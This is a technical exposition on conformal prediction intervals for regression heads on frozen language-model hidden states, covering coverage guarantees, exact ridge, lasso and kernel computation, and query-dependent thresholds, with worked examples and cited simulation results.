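Gibbs and Candès checked the result on simulated data with τ = 0.1 and a 90% target. In each of 100 trials they drew new coefficients and a new training set, then measured coverage on 2,000 test points. With n = 200, the full method's coverage was close to the target for every number of features. The uncorrected interval's coverage was below the target throughout, and clearly so even with d = 10 or 20, which many analysts would consider a modest number of features for 200 labels. At n = 800, the coverage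 of both methods clustered tightly around the values the theory predicts.

The experiment shows that thresholds taken from training residuals need a correction for overfitting. It does not include split conformal prediction, which uses no training residuals and also reaches the target, with one fit. The full method is therefore preferable to the split method only if its intervals are narrower, which Gibbs and Candès do not measure.

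They also prove that a developer can save computation by choosing the penalty τ once, from the n labelled points alone. Strict symmetry would require choosing it again in every refit, with the new query and the candidate label included. With a single choice, coverage still tends to 1 − α as long as τ stays above some positive number. In a simulation with d/n = 0.25, they chose τ by leave-one-out cross-validation from values between 0 and 2, and coverage approached the target about as fast as with τ fixed at 0.1. However, the guarantee then holds only for large samples, rather than exactly for finite ones. The proof also covers only the choice of penalty, so it doesn't justify choosing prompts or layers on the labelled texts.

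The theory assumes that the label is a linear function of the features plus independent, continuous noise. It also assumes that the features are independent apart from their common size λ, and that no small group of coefficients dominates. But hidden states have strongly correlated dimensions, and ratings are bounded and discrete. Gibbs and Candès expect similar results for correlated features but do not prove them. They extend the theorem to smooth loss functions that give outliers less weight, and support the same conclusion for the lasso and quantile regression with informal calculations and simulations. Marginal coverage with a fixed penalty holds without any of these assumptions.

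### Coverage from a single set of ratings

In split conformal prediction, the coverage obtained from one calibration set follows a known distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that a new text's residual is at most t, so that a threshold q has coverage F(q). If the residuals are independent and continuous, applying F to the n calibration residuals gives n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these, which has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the same distribution from ranks.

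This distribution has mean k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage from the first section. Its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)), which gives the following values for α = 0.1.

| Calibration labels | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | One calibration set in 20 gives less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 84.8% |
| 350 | 90.0% | 1.6 points | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% |

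*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only mean coverage, while the lower tail of the coverage distribution gives the frequency of bad calibration sets. With 1,000 labels, that distribution gives a lower bound of 88.4% on coverage, compared with 86% from Vovk's general bound. Ties can only raise the coverage.

Checking coverage on further rated texts adds sampling noise. With 500 test texts, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 88% does not indicate a fault. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) gives the exact distribution for this case, a Beta-Binomial.

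Full conformal prediction has no such universal law, because its residuals all come from a fit to the same data. Hatstatt and colleagues therefore measured how much its coverage varies. They fitted a polynomial with 56 terms to 200 values of a test function, and repeated this 100 times with new points. The full method's coverage varied about as much as that of a split method with a calibration set in addition to the 200 points, although the full method used only the 200. They caution that its guarantee for a single training set could weaken considerably when the numbers of terms and points are similar.

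### When coverage depends on the dataset

Bian and Barber's worst case, in which about a tenth of datasets give almost no coverage at α = 0.1, relies on a peculiar fitting procedure. In a version with concrete numbers, the procedure assigns every text a number from 0 to 999, evenly spread over the population. To predict a text's label, it adds the numbers of all the other texts in the fit and keeps the last three digits. If the result is below about 100, it predicts an extremely high label, and otherwise it predicts 0. The procedure is symmetric because the order of the texts makes no difference.

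For a new text, "all the other texts" are the n labelled ones, so every new text has the same total. In about one dataset in ten, that total is below 100 and every new text gets the absurd prediction. Each labelled text's total excludes its own number, so these totals differ, and about nine in ten labelled texts get the prediction 0. Most residuals, and therefore the threshold, are of ordinary size, so the interval around the absurd prediction misses nearly every true label.

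No one would use this procedure, but Bian and Barber found a milder version of the problem in ridge regression with a penalty close to zero. For each of four numbers of features, they drew 200 datasets of 500 labels and measured coverage on 1,000 test points. With 125, 250 and 1,000 features, full conformal coverage stayed near 90% across datasets. With 500 features it varied widely, and in a large fraction of datasets it fell well short of the target. When the number of features is close to the number of labels and the penalty is tiny, changing a few labels can alter the predictions drastically. Split conformal coverage stayed near 90% in all four cases, even with 250 features, where the model was just as unstable because it was fitted on only 250 labels. The held-out residuals are independent once the model is fitted, so they measure that model's error, however poor the model is.

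The result for 1,000 features is encouraging for hidden states, which usually have more dimensions than there are ratings. The training residuals are then very small, but the method uses only their ranks. The risk arises when d is close to n and there is almost no penalty, and a developer can avoid it by raising the penalty. Gibbs and Candès's theorem likewise requires a penalty that does not vanish.

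Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, identify a general condition that rules out the worst case. They measure stability by β, the average change in the prediction for a training point when m further points join the fit. They also widen the criterion slightly, and keep a candidate if its residual exceeds the usual threshold by no more than a margin γ. With probability at least 1 − 3δ − (2β/γ)^(1/3) over the labelled data, the error rate on new queries is then below

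α + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2 min(n, m))) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3).

When m is as large as n, the guarantee is weak at these data sizes. With 700 labels, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone adds 14 points to the error rate, so even a perfectly stable model is guaranteed only 76% coverage, for 85% of datasets. If predictions move by an average of 0.0001 rating points and the margin is 0.1, the last term adds another 25 points. The theorem helps explain why stable models behave well, but it can't be used to certify a particular head. As the number of labels grows without limit, the guarantee requires only that adding a single point changes the predictions less and less, and the margin can shrink to zero.

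Removing the margin for finite samples is difficult because a full conformal set need not be an interval, so a slightly looser criterion could admit many more labels. A developer also cannot establish stability by experiment. Liang and Barber cite a proof that no assumption-free test can do much better than guessing. Some methods, including ridge regression with a substantial penalty, are stable by construction. Gibbs and Candès verify the condition in their setting and show that coverage there tends to exactly 1 − α without any margin.

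Later work keeps stability as the central assumption. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) seeks faster rates under a stricter form of stability, and *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for full conformal prediction largely depend on stability assumptions. Stability also helps alternatives that need less computation. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* proves that, for a stable model scored by its error on left-out points, full conformal prediction and the ordinary jackknife have the same training-conditional guarantee in large samples. The jackknife needs only n + 1 fits, however many queries and candidate labels there are.

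## For which regression heads can the full conformal interval be computed exactly?

Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate label, but for some fitting methods a formula gives the results of all the refits. Ridge regression is the most useful of these methods for a head on a frozen language model. Its predictions change linearly with any one label, so a single fit and a sort give the exact prediction set, even if the label can be any real number. Nouretdinov, Melluish and Vovk published the method in 2001.

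### Residuals as straight lines

Let xᵢ be the feature vector of labelled text i. With a penalty of ρ, the ridge solution uses the inverse of the matrix M = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ + ρI, where the sum runs over the n labelled texts. Write eᵢ for the residual of text i in this fit, and ŷ for the prediction it gives for a new query with features x. The refit depends on two further quantities:

g = xᵀM⁻¹x and gᵢ = xᵢᵀM⁻¹x.

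The first is large when the query is unlike the labelled texts. The second measures how strongly the query and text i affect each other's predictions.

Adding the query to the fit turns M into M + xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

(M + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − M⁻¹xxᵀM⁻¹/(1 + g).

Refitting with the query labelled y changes the coefficients by M⁻¹x(y − ŷ)/(1 + g), so every residual of the refitted model is a linear function a + b·y of the candidate label.

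| Residual | In full | Constant a | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query's | (y − ŷ)/(1 + g) | −ŷ/(1 + g) | 1/(1 + g) |
| Text i's | eᵢ − gᵢ(y − ŷ)/(1 + g) | eᵢ + gᵢŷ/(1 + g) | −gᵢ/(1 + g) |

The query's leverage h equals g/(1 + g), so the slope of its residual is 1 − h.

### From lines to an interval

The candidate's rank can change only where its residual is as large as another one in absolute value. For text i this happens at two labels, called changepoints:

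ŷ + eᵢ(1 + g)/(1 + gᵢ) and ŷ − eᵢ(1 + g)/(1 − gᵢ).

Suppose that gᵢ lies between −1 and 1 for every text. Then text i's residual is at least as large as the candidate's between its two changepoints, and smaller outside them. The candidate's residual is zero at the prediction ŷ, so ŷ always lies between the two changepoints. As y moves away from ŷ in either direction, the candidate's residual becomes larger than each of the others in turn and stays larger. The exact set is therefore a single interval. Its upper end is the k-th smallest of the n upper changepoints, and its lower end is the k-th largest of the n lower ones, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.

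The mean-predictor example with labels 2, 3, 3 and 4 is ridge regression with no penalty and one feature that equals 1 for every text. Both g and gᵢ are 1/4, and ŷ is 3. The label 2 has changepoints 2 and 4⅔, the label 4 has changepoints 1⅓ and 4, and each label 3 has both changepoints at 3. With α = 0.2, k is 4, so the interval runs from the lowest lower changepoint, 1⅓, to the highest upper changepoint, 4⅔, the same as before.

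The sort is unnecessary for ratings with 13 possible values, because the user can put each value into the residual formulas and count how many residuals are at least as large as the candidate's.

A variant ranks the signed residuals instead, once for each end of the interval, with an error rate of α/2 each time. This leaves one changepoint per text, the first of the two above, and *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) gives the method in a few lines of pseudocode. However, 90% coverage then takes at least 19 labels instead of 9. Burnaev and Vovk (2014), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, compared this variant with the Bayesian interval, which is the shortest valid one when the labels are linear in the features with normal noise. With a fixed number of features, the difference between the ends of the two intervals shrinks like 1/√n. For 500 labels and 90% coverage, their formula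 gives a typical difference of just under a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so the conformal interval is nearly as short as the Bayesian one when the Bayesian assumptions hold.

### When the set has gaps

If gᵢ is above 1 or below −1, text i's residual grows faster than the candidate's as y moves far from the prediction. A distant label can then rank as a better fit than a nearer one. Burnaev and Nazarov (2016), in *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression*, list the shapes the conformal set can take as a result, including separate intervals, half-lines and isolated points.

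For example, suppose four labelled texts each have one feature with value 1 and a label of 3, the penalty ρ is 4, and the new query's feature is 16. Then ŷ = 24, g = 32 and gᵢ = 2. The changepoints are 40.5 and 73.5 for all four texts, and the candidate's residual is the largest only between them. At α = 0.2, the set therefore contains every label below 40.5 and every label above 73.5. This happens because the query's leverage is 32/33, so changing its label strongly shifts the whole fit.

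Kaul and Gordon (2024), in *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data*, prove that this cannot happen when the penalty ρ is at least the largest squared length of any feature vector, including the query's. If the developer scales every hidden state to length 1, a penalty of 1 meets this condition for every query. Kaul and Gordon's simplified algorithm, which they describe as mildly approximate, returns the exact set under this condition because every text's range contains the model's own prediction.

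### Leave-one-out and studentised residuals

The method can rank leave-one-out or studentised residuals instead of fitted ones. The leave-one-out residual is the fitted residual divided by 1 minus its leverage, and the studentised residual is the fitted residual divided by the square root of 1 minus its leverage. Leverages depend on the features but not on the labels, so both kinds of residual are still linear in y, and the same procedure finds the exact set. All three kinds have the same coverage guarantee.

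Fitted, studentised and leave-one-out residuals differ in how the interval responds to an unusual query. If the query's label barely affects the other residuals, fitted residuals widen the interval by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the query's leverage, studentised residuals widen it by 1/√(1 − h), and leave-one-out residuals don't widen it at all. At a leverage of 0.75, the factors are 4, 2 and 1. For least squares with constant noise, the standard deviation of the error on a new query grows by exactly 1/√(1 − h), so studentised residuals widen the interval by the right amount.

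Studentised residuals also rule out gaps. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels*, prove that the candidate's rank always rises with y when the residuals are signed and studentised, whereas a point of extreme leverage can break this for the other two kinds. The same reasoning covers the absolute values of these residuals. With any positive penalty, the matrix that turns labels into residuals is positive definite, so the candidate's studentised residual has a steeper slope than any other and the set is one interval. In the example with the feature value of 16, this interval runs from 10.7 to 30.4. Studentised residuals are the natural default for a ridge head because they require no condition on the size of the penalty.

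### Lasso and nearest neighbours

As long as the same lasso coefficients are non-zero and keep their signs, the fit is linear in the candidate label, as in ridge regression. *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy* (Lei, 2017) uses this to follow the fit as the label changes.

1. Give the query the model's own prediction as its label. Adding a point that the model already predicts perfectly leaves the fit unchanged, so no refit is needed.
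2. Move the label away from that value, and calculate where the first feature will enter or leave the model.
3. Up to that label the residuals are straight lines, so find the changepoints as in ridge regression.
4. Update the list of features in the model and continue with the new slopes.

The set is one interval if gᵢ, computed from the features in the model, stays between −1 and 1. Lei compared the exact method with a grid of candidate labels and with split conformal prediction. The table shows the results for a linear relation with normal noise and a 90% target, with times for 100 queries.

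| Data | Method | Width | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, 10 features | Grid | 3.57 | 91.1% | 32.2 |
| | Exact | 3.51 | 90.5% | 0.045 |
| | Split | 3.77 | 91.0% | 0.008 |
| 200 labels, 500 features | Grid | 4.15 | 93.7% | 93.9 |
| | Exact | 3.61 | 89.5% | 7.8 |
| | Split | 4.09 | 89.9% | 0.01 |

With 500 features, the exact intervals were 12% narrower than the split ones. Only five features mattered in this simulation, and they had large effects, so extra labels helped the lasso find them. The earlier ridge comparison with 490 features showed no such gain. Rounding at the ends of the coarse grid made the intervals too wide, which hid the advantage.

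The path is harder to follow for other losses. *Conformalization of Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (2023) extends path-following to robust and asymmetric losses, with small numerical errors. On the paper's largest dataset, the lasso path took 150 seconds to compute, compared with 501 seconds for an earlier approximate method.

Nearest-neighbour regression predicts a text's label by averaging the labels of the most similar texts. Similarity depends only on the features, so changing the candidate label never changes the neighbours. With ten neighbours, raising the candidate label by 1 raises the prediction for a labelled text by 0.1 if the query is among that text's neighbours, and otherwise has no effect. The query's own residual has slope 1, because its prediction leaves out its own label. This slope is steeper than those of the other residuals whenever the average includes at least two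 neighbours, which guarantees a single interval.

The slow step is finding the neighbours of every labelled text again for each query. The method in *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi, 2021) stores the distances between labelled texts and updates only the texts that gain the query as a neighbour. With 100,000 labelled points, this cut the time for one prediction from an hour to 9.3 seconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for split conformal prediction.

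Cherubin and colleagues' general principle is that full conformal prediction becomes practical when a model can be updated quickly both after adding an example (incremental learning) and after removing one (decremental learning). Random forests benefit much less. With about 46,000 training points, a single prediction still took 43 hours, down from 82. Cherubin and colleagues expect boosting and gradient descent to be especially difficult, because each training step depends on the examples before it. A neural network trained by gradient descent, however small, is therefore outside the class of heads whose interval can be computed exactly, and its refits can only be approximated.

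### The cost of a ridge head on 500 ratings

Suppose a developer has 500 human ratings and a frozen model whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The matrix M would be 4,096 by 4,096, so with fewer texts than features it is cheaper to work with dot products between texts. This is the kernel form, or dual form, of ridge regression. Let K be the 500-by-500 matrix of dot products between labelled texts, v the list of 500 dot products between the query and those texts, and κ the query's dot product with itself. Let Y be the list of labels and w = (K + ρI)⁻¹v. Then

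ŷ = wᵀY, gᵢ = wᵢ and 1 + g = (κ + ρ − vᵀw)/ρ.

These are all the quantities in the residual formulas. The inverse of K + ρI is the same for every query, so it needs to be computed only once. Vovk and colleagues give an equivalent procedure.

For comparison, a transformer with a hidden state of this size typically has about 7 billion weights and uses each in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The table lists the number of these multiply-adds for texts of 500 tokens.

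| Step | Multiply-adds | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products between labelled texts | 513 million | Once |
| Inverse of K + ρI | 125 million | Once |
| Dot products between query and labelled texts | 2.05 million | Per query |
| Computing w | 0.25 million | Per query |
| Residuals, changepoints and sorting | About 0.02 million | Per query |
| Language model's forward pass | 3.5 trillion | Per query |

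The interval takes about 2.3 million multiply-adds per query, around 1.5 million times fewer than the forward pass. For 1,000 queries, the whole conformal calculation, including one-time steps, takes less than half as much arithmetic as running the language model on a single token. Split conformal prediction needs the same forward passes, so with a ridge head it saves too little computation for that to be a reason to prefer it.

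Standardizing the features with means and standard deviations from other texts keeps K the same for every query, whereas computing them from all 501 texts would change K each time. The ridge penalty pulls predictions towards zero, which is outside the 1-to-5 rating scale. Subtracting the judge's output score from every label solves this, because the head then learns a correction to that score, and a strong penalty leaves the score unchanged. Adding the output score back to both ends of the interval gives an interval for the rating.

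### What a linear head misses

A linear head can capture only the part of the score that is linear in the hidden state. If human ratings are highest for texts of moderate length, and the hidden state encodes length along one direction, the head can learn that ratings rise or fall with length but not that they peak in the middle. The variation that the head can't explain makes the intervals wider.

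Replacing the dot product in the kernel form with another measure of similarity can remedy this with almost no extra computation. One option is the Laplacian kernel, which falls off exponentially with the distance between two hidden states. The head is then nonlinear in the features but still linear in the labels, so the interval can still be computed exactly. Vovk and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated points whose labels depended on sines and cosines of two inputs. The ordinary dot product put the predicted distribution in the wrong place, while the Laplacian kernel came close to the ideal Bayesian answer. It is less clear that the kernel would do as well with 4,096 features and 500 ratings, because distances between points tend to become more alike as the number of features grows.

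A better kernel does not make the width vary with the noise. In another of their simulations, labels were spread evenly between −x and x, so the label at x = 0 was always 0. The predicted distribution there was still almost as wide as at x = 1, because the method fits the spread of the residuals across all the labelled points, not only those that resemble the query.

### Choosing the layer or the prompt

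Choosing the layer that best predicts the 500 ratings breaks symmetry, as does choosing the prompt on the labelled texts. Kaul and Gordon also rule out using the labelled outcomes to build the kernel. They warn that the kernel would then be checked against the same data used to build it, and a dishonest analyst could obtain almost any conclusion.

There can be many such choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, varies the layer, the distance measure and other settings between models and datasets. Using 500 ratings to choose among 32 layers may do little harm in practice, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

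When choosing a layer, the developer can restore the coverage guarantee with little extra computation by repeating the choice inside every refit. Each layer's leave-one-out residuals are linear in the candidate label, so the sum of their squares over all 501 texts is quadratic in that label. For each candidate, the method picks the layer with the smallest sum and ranks the residuals from that layer. With 13 possible ratings and 32 layers, it compares 416 sums per query. One forward pass supplies the hidden states of all the layers, and the extra arithmetic is about 1% of the computation needed to run the model on one token. The resulting set is exact, though it may have gaps where the chosen layer changes. The same calculation works for choosing a prompt, but each prompt needs its own forward pass.

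### Tests so far

A brief search found no published test of full conformal ridge or kernel regression on language-model embeddings. The nearest work differs in its calibration, inputs or type of head. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains classifiers on the hidden states of the input and calibrates them on separate validation data, so it uses split rather than full conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) describes two regression heads. One is linear, but its only input is the prompt's log-probability. The other takes the last token's hidden state, but it is a neural network, so the exact formulas do not apply to it.

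The case for a ridge head therefore rests on the algebra and on tests with features other than hidden states. The algebra determines the computing time and the coverage, but the intervals' width depends on how well hidden states predict ratings. Burnaev and Nazarov tested kernel ridge regression on simulated functions of one or two inputs. On one function with 1,500 training points, Bayesian intervals designed to miss 10% of labels missed up to 35% when their settings were wrong. The conformal error rates stayed within 3.2 percentage points of the target in every setting. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* likewise reports that Bayesian intervals can mislead, whereas conformal ridge intervals at worst become too wide to be useful.

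Kaul and Gordon study the setting closest to that of a developer with a few hundred ratings. They predict the effects of medical treatments from at most about 500 trials, which they consider too few to split. They propose using embeddings from a foundation model as features and a ridge regression to correct a fixed initial prediction, much as a head would correct a judge's score. In their simulations, full conformal intervals were narrower than intervals that left the same initial prediction uncorrected and used all the labels for calibration. This favours refitting a head over refitting only the threshold. But the simulations used tabular biomedical data and artificial initial predictions, so they don't show how much a head would gain from a language model's hidden states.

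## Can only the threshold be refit, so that the width suits the query?

A kernel ridge head can improve the prediction, but its intervals still have nearly the same width for every query. This is a weakness when a judge is much less accurate on some texts than on others. In the earlier mix of 90% news summaries and 10% dialogue summaries, the judge's errors might be roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.4 rating points for news and 1 for dialogues. Split conformal prediction with a 90% target would then set a single threshold of about 0.75, and its intervals would contain the human rating for 94% of the news summaries but only 55% of the dialogue summaries.

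Thresholds of 0.66 for news and 1.64 for dialogues would give 90% coverage in each group. The average width would rise only from 1.50 to 1.51 points, because news intervals would get shorter while dialogue intervals would grow to 3.3 points. That is most of the 1-to-5 scale, but it matches how unreliable the judge is on dialogues.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, found similar gaps in sets of language-model answers to trivia questions. A single threshold with a 75% target produced sets that contained a correct answer 74.9% of the time overall, but only 56.7% in the worse of two groups of questions.

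### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every query

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each query. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates the result, mentioned in the first section, that rules this out. If labels can be any real number, a method that guarantees coverage at every query for every possible distribution must produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every query.

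On a bounded scale, the interval's expected length must be at least 1 − α of the scale. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a text has no chance of appearing among the labelled ones, and people would rate it close to 3.8. Now suppose instead that their ratings of this text are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and nothing else changes. The labelled data have the same distribution in both cases, so the method must treat the text the same way. But to contain an evenly spread rating 90% of the time, the interval must average at least 3.6 points, which is 90% of the scale. It must therefore be that long on average even if everyone would rate the text 3.8. A method that returned the whole scale 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would do just as well.

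Every real text has some chance of appearing among the labelled ones, but this makes little difference. With 500 labels and a text that makes up one query in a million, the same argument still requires 3.598 points. Assuming that similar texts get similar ratings would rule out the altered world, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the queries. Marginal coverage of 99% achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they are at most a tenth of its queries. But intervals with 99% coverage are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every group of that size, so a useful guarantee has to apply to a narrower choice of groups.

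### A threshold that depends on the query

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the user make that choice. They start from the fact that a method has exact coverage at every query if and only if

E[f(X) · (1{the interval contains Y} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the query, where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. They then require this only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If f equals 1 for dialogues and 0 for other texts, the condition is coverage among dialogues. (A non-negative f can also describe a change in the mix of queries, so the guarantee extends to some covariate shifts.)

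The user lists d query features Φ(x), such as a constant, an indicator for dialogues and the length of the text. The class consists of all their linear combinations. The language model and its output score ŷ stay fixed, and for each candidate label y the method does the following:

1. Add the candidate's residual, |y − ŷ|, to the residuals of the n labelled texts.
2. Fit a quantile regression to all n + 1 residuals. This gives a threshold g(x) that is a linear function of the features.
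3. Keep y if its residual is at most the fitted threshold for the new query.

Quantile regression minimizes the pinball loss. A residual R above the threshold g adds (1 − α)(R − g) to the loss, and a residual below it adds α(g − R). With α = 0.1, raising a constant threshold by a small amount δ reduces the loss by 0.9δ for every residual above it and increases the loss by 0.1δ for every residual below it. The total loss is therefore smallest when about nine residuals lie below the threshold for each one above.

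If the only feature is a constant, every text has the same threshold, and the method keeps a candidate when its residual is among the k smallest of the n + 1. (If several constants minimize the loss, the method must choose the smallest.) This is split conformal prediction, which is therefore full conformal prediction applied to the threshold alone. With more features, the threshold varies with the query, and the proof is similar. At the best fit, at most a tenth of the dialogue residuals lie above the threshold, because otherwise raising the dialogue coefficient would reduce the loss. The fit treats a new dialogue the same way as the labelled ones, so its true residual is above the threshold at most a tenth of the time.

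A developer could instead fit the regression once, on the n labelled texts without the new query. The threshold then adapts to the labelled residuals but not to the new one, which is the overfitting problem described earlier for regression heads. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage with this shortcut fell clearly below the target when there was one feature for every 10 or 20 labels, while the method that includes the new query stayed close to the target.

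The thresholds can also correct bias in the judge, which a symmetric interval around ŷ cannot do. In the two-sided version, separate regressions fit the 5th and 95th percentiles of the signed residual y − ŷ. If a judge rates dialogues half a point too high, both percentiles and the interval move down by half a point for dialogues. A regression head can still correct errors that the chosen features don't capture.

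### One fit instead of a search over labels

Followed literally, the procedure requires a new regression for every candidate label. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by using the dual of the regression, a second optimization problem with the same optimal value. The dual gives each of the n + 1 texts a weight ηᵢ between −α and 1 − α, and maximizes

Σ ηᵢRᵢ subject to Σ ηᵢΦ(xᵢ) = 0.

A text whose residual is below the threshold has weight −α, and one whose residual is above it has weight 1 − α. Only texts exactly on the threshold can have weights in between. The method keeps a candidate if its weight is less than 1 − α.

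With 19 labels, α = 0.1 and only a constant feature, the 20 weights must sum to zero. The two largest residuals get 0.9 each and the other 18 get −0.1 each. The method rejects a candidate if its residual is one of the two largest, which is the rule from the first section.

The candidate's weight can only rise or stay the same as its residual grows. To see why, let the residual increase from r to r′, and let η and η′ be the optimal weights before and after. The weights η are at least as good as η′ when the residual is r, and η′ are at least as good as η when it is r′. Adding these two inequalities leaves

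(r′ − r)(η′ₙ₊₁ − ηₙ₊₁) ≥ 0.

If the method rejects a candidate, it therefore rejects every candidate further from ŷ. The accepted residuals run from zero to a single cutoff r*, so the prediction set is the interval from ŷ − r* to ŷ + r*.

Binary search can find the cutoff, but sensitivity analysis is faster when the number of features is modest. Because the regression is a linear program, it gives the range over which the candidate's residual can move before the solution changes form. The method fits the regression once on the labelled texts, then updates that fit for each query. On a 2020 laptop, Gibbs and colleagues found this substantially faster than fitting one ordinary quantile regression per query. Running time depended much more on the number of features than on the number of labels.

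### How many groups the labels can support

Suppose the features are indicators for a list 𝒢 of groups, which may overlap. For every group G on the list,

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains Y | X in G) ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢|/((n + 1) · P(X in G)),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups. The lower bound holds for any distribution, while the upper bound requires residuals that vary continuously. With human ratings, ties can push coverage above it. The upper bound limits how much coverage, and therefore width, the method can waste. The table gives its value for a 90% target.

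| Labels | Groups | Share of queries in the group | Upper bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 50% | 90.8% |
| 500 | 2 | 10% | 94.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 50% | 94.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10% | 92.0% |

With 500 ratings and ten groups, the bound therefore allows every interval for a group with a tenth of the queries to span the whole scale. That is the worst case, and the actual coverage may be much closer to 90%.

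If the groups don't overlap, the method is the same as running split conformal prediction separately in each one, and any group with fewer than nine labels gets an interval that covers the whole scale. The regression is useful when groups overlap. Suppose only three labelled texts are long, non-English dialogues. The threshold for a new text of this kind is the sum of three coefficients, one for each property, and the method estimates each coefficient from all the labelled texts with that property.

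Randomizing the cutoff removes the excess coverage. The method compares the candidate's weight with a random number drawn uniformly between −α and 1 − α, instead of with 1 − α itself, and coverage in each group is then exactly 1 − α. However, the same query can get a different interval each time. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) avoids randomization for this reason. It applies the same regression to classifiers, with features built from the classifier's confidence and a trust score.

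### More features than labels

A frozen model's whole hidden state cannot be used as the features. With 4,096 features and 500 labels, the regression can pass through every residual, including the candidate's, so each candidate lies exactly on its own threshold and the method returns the whole scale as the interval. A penalty on the coefficients, as in ridge regression, prevents this, but the method no longer guarantees exact coverage for the penalized features. Gibbs and colleagues show how to estimate the shortfall from the fitted regression.

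They tested this on data about violent crime in American communities, using 650 communities to fit a linear prediction, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They left a constant and the percentages of residents in four racial groups unpenalized, and added a penalized kernel part that lets the threshold vary smoothly with all the features of a community. Over 200 random splits, coverage was close to 90% when they weighted communities by any of the four percentages, whereas split conformal prediction reached 90% only on average. The estimates also showed that the penalty left coverage too low for communities with older residents and too high for those with high incomes. A developer could use such estimates to find kinds of text whose intervals are too short.

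The kernel version is slow because it refits the regression at every step of the search for the cutoff. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a path, much as the exact lasso method does. As the candidate's residual grows, the coefficients change linearly until a text reaches or leaves the threshold. The algorithm jumps from one such event to the next and solves equations only for the texts exactly on the threshold, usually a small fraction of the total. It also uses a path to choose the penalty strength.

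In a simulation with a linear predictor, the algorithm took 22 seconds, compared with 1,333 for the older kernel method. Liu and colleagues also predicted properties of molecules with neural networks, reducing each network's 64-number embedding to three components before applying the kernel. The table shows times and average widths for a 90% target.

| Data | SpeedCP: seconds (width) | Older kernel method: seconds (width) | Split: seconds (width) |
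|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 31 (1.14) | 1,531 (1.92) | under 0.01 (1.12) |
| QM7b | 33 (0.90) | 1,890 (1.45) | under 0.01 (1.00) |
| ESOL | 15 (1.79) | 625 (2.68) | under 0.01 (1.80) |

Liu and colleagues attribute the older method's wide intervals to a solver that returns approximate, conservative solutions. Their choice of kernel settings may also have helped SpeedCP produce narrower intervals. SpeedCP's average widths were about the same as those of split conformal prediction or slightly smaller, so its advantage over split conformal prediction is mainly in how it varies the width across queries. On QM7b, its coverage was close to 90% in every region of the embedding, while split conformal prediction fell short in some.

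The reduction to three components matters for language models too, because kernels rely on distances, which become less informative with thousands of features. In the same study, a competing method that weights nearby points had no effect on brain scans with 256 features, where it gave every point nearly the same weight. Like any preprocessing, the reduction must treat the labelled texts and the new one alike.

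### Uses with language models

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, first applied these thresholds to language models, to remove false claims from long answers. A scoring function rates each claim in an answer, and a filter deletes the claims that score below a threshold. In calibration, an answer's nonconformity score is the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. Earlier work used a single threshold for all prompts, so the share of answers with no remaining errors could vary by topic.

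They used a set of medical questions and 8,516 biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, which they grouped by page popularity. Making the threshold depend on popularity evened out the error rates between well-known and obscure people. Such a filter can delete most of an answer when the scoring function is poor, and they proposed two remedies. One is to let the promised error rate vary with the prompt, so that a difficult question gets a weaker guarantee but a more useful answer. The other is to train the scoring function so that more claims survive the filter, which raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

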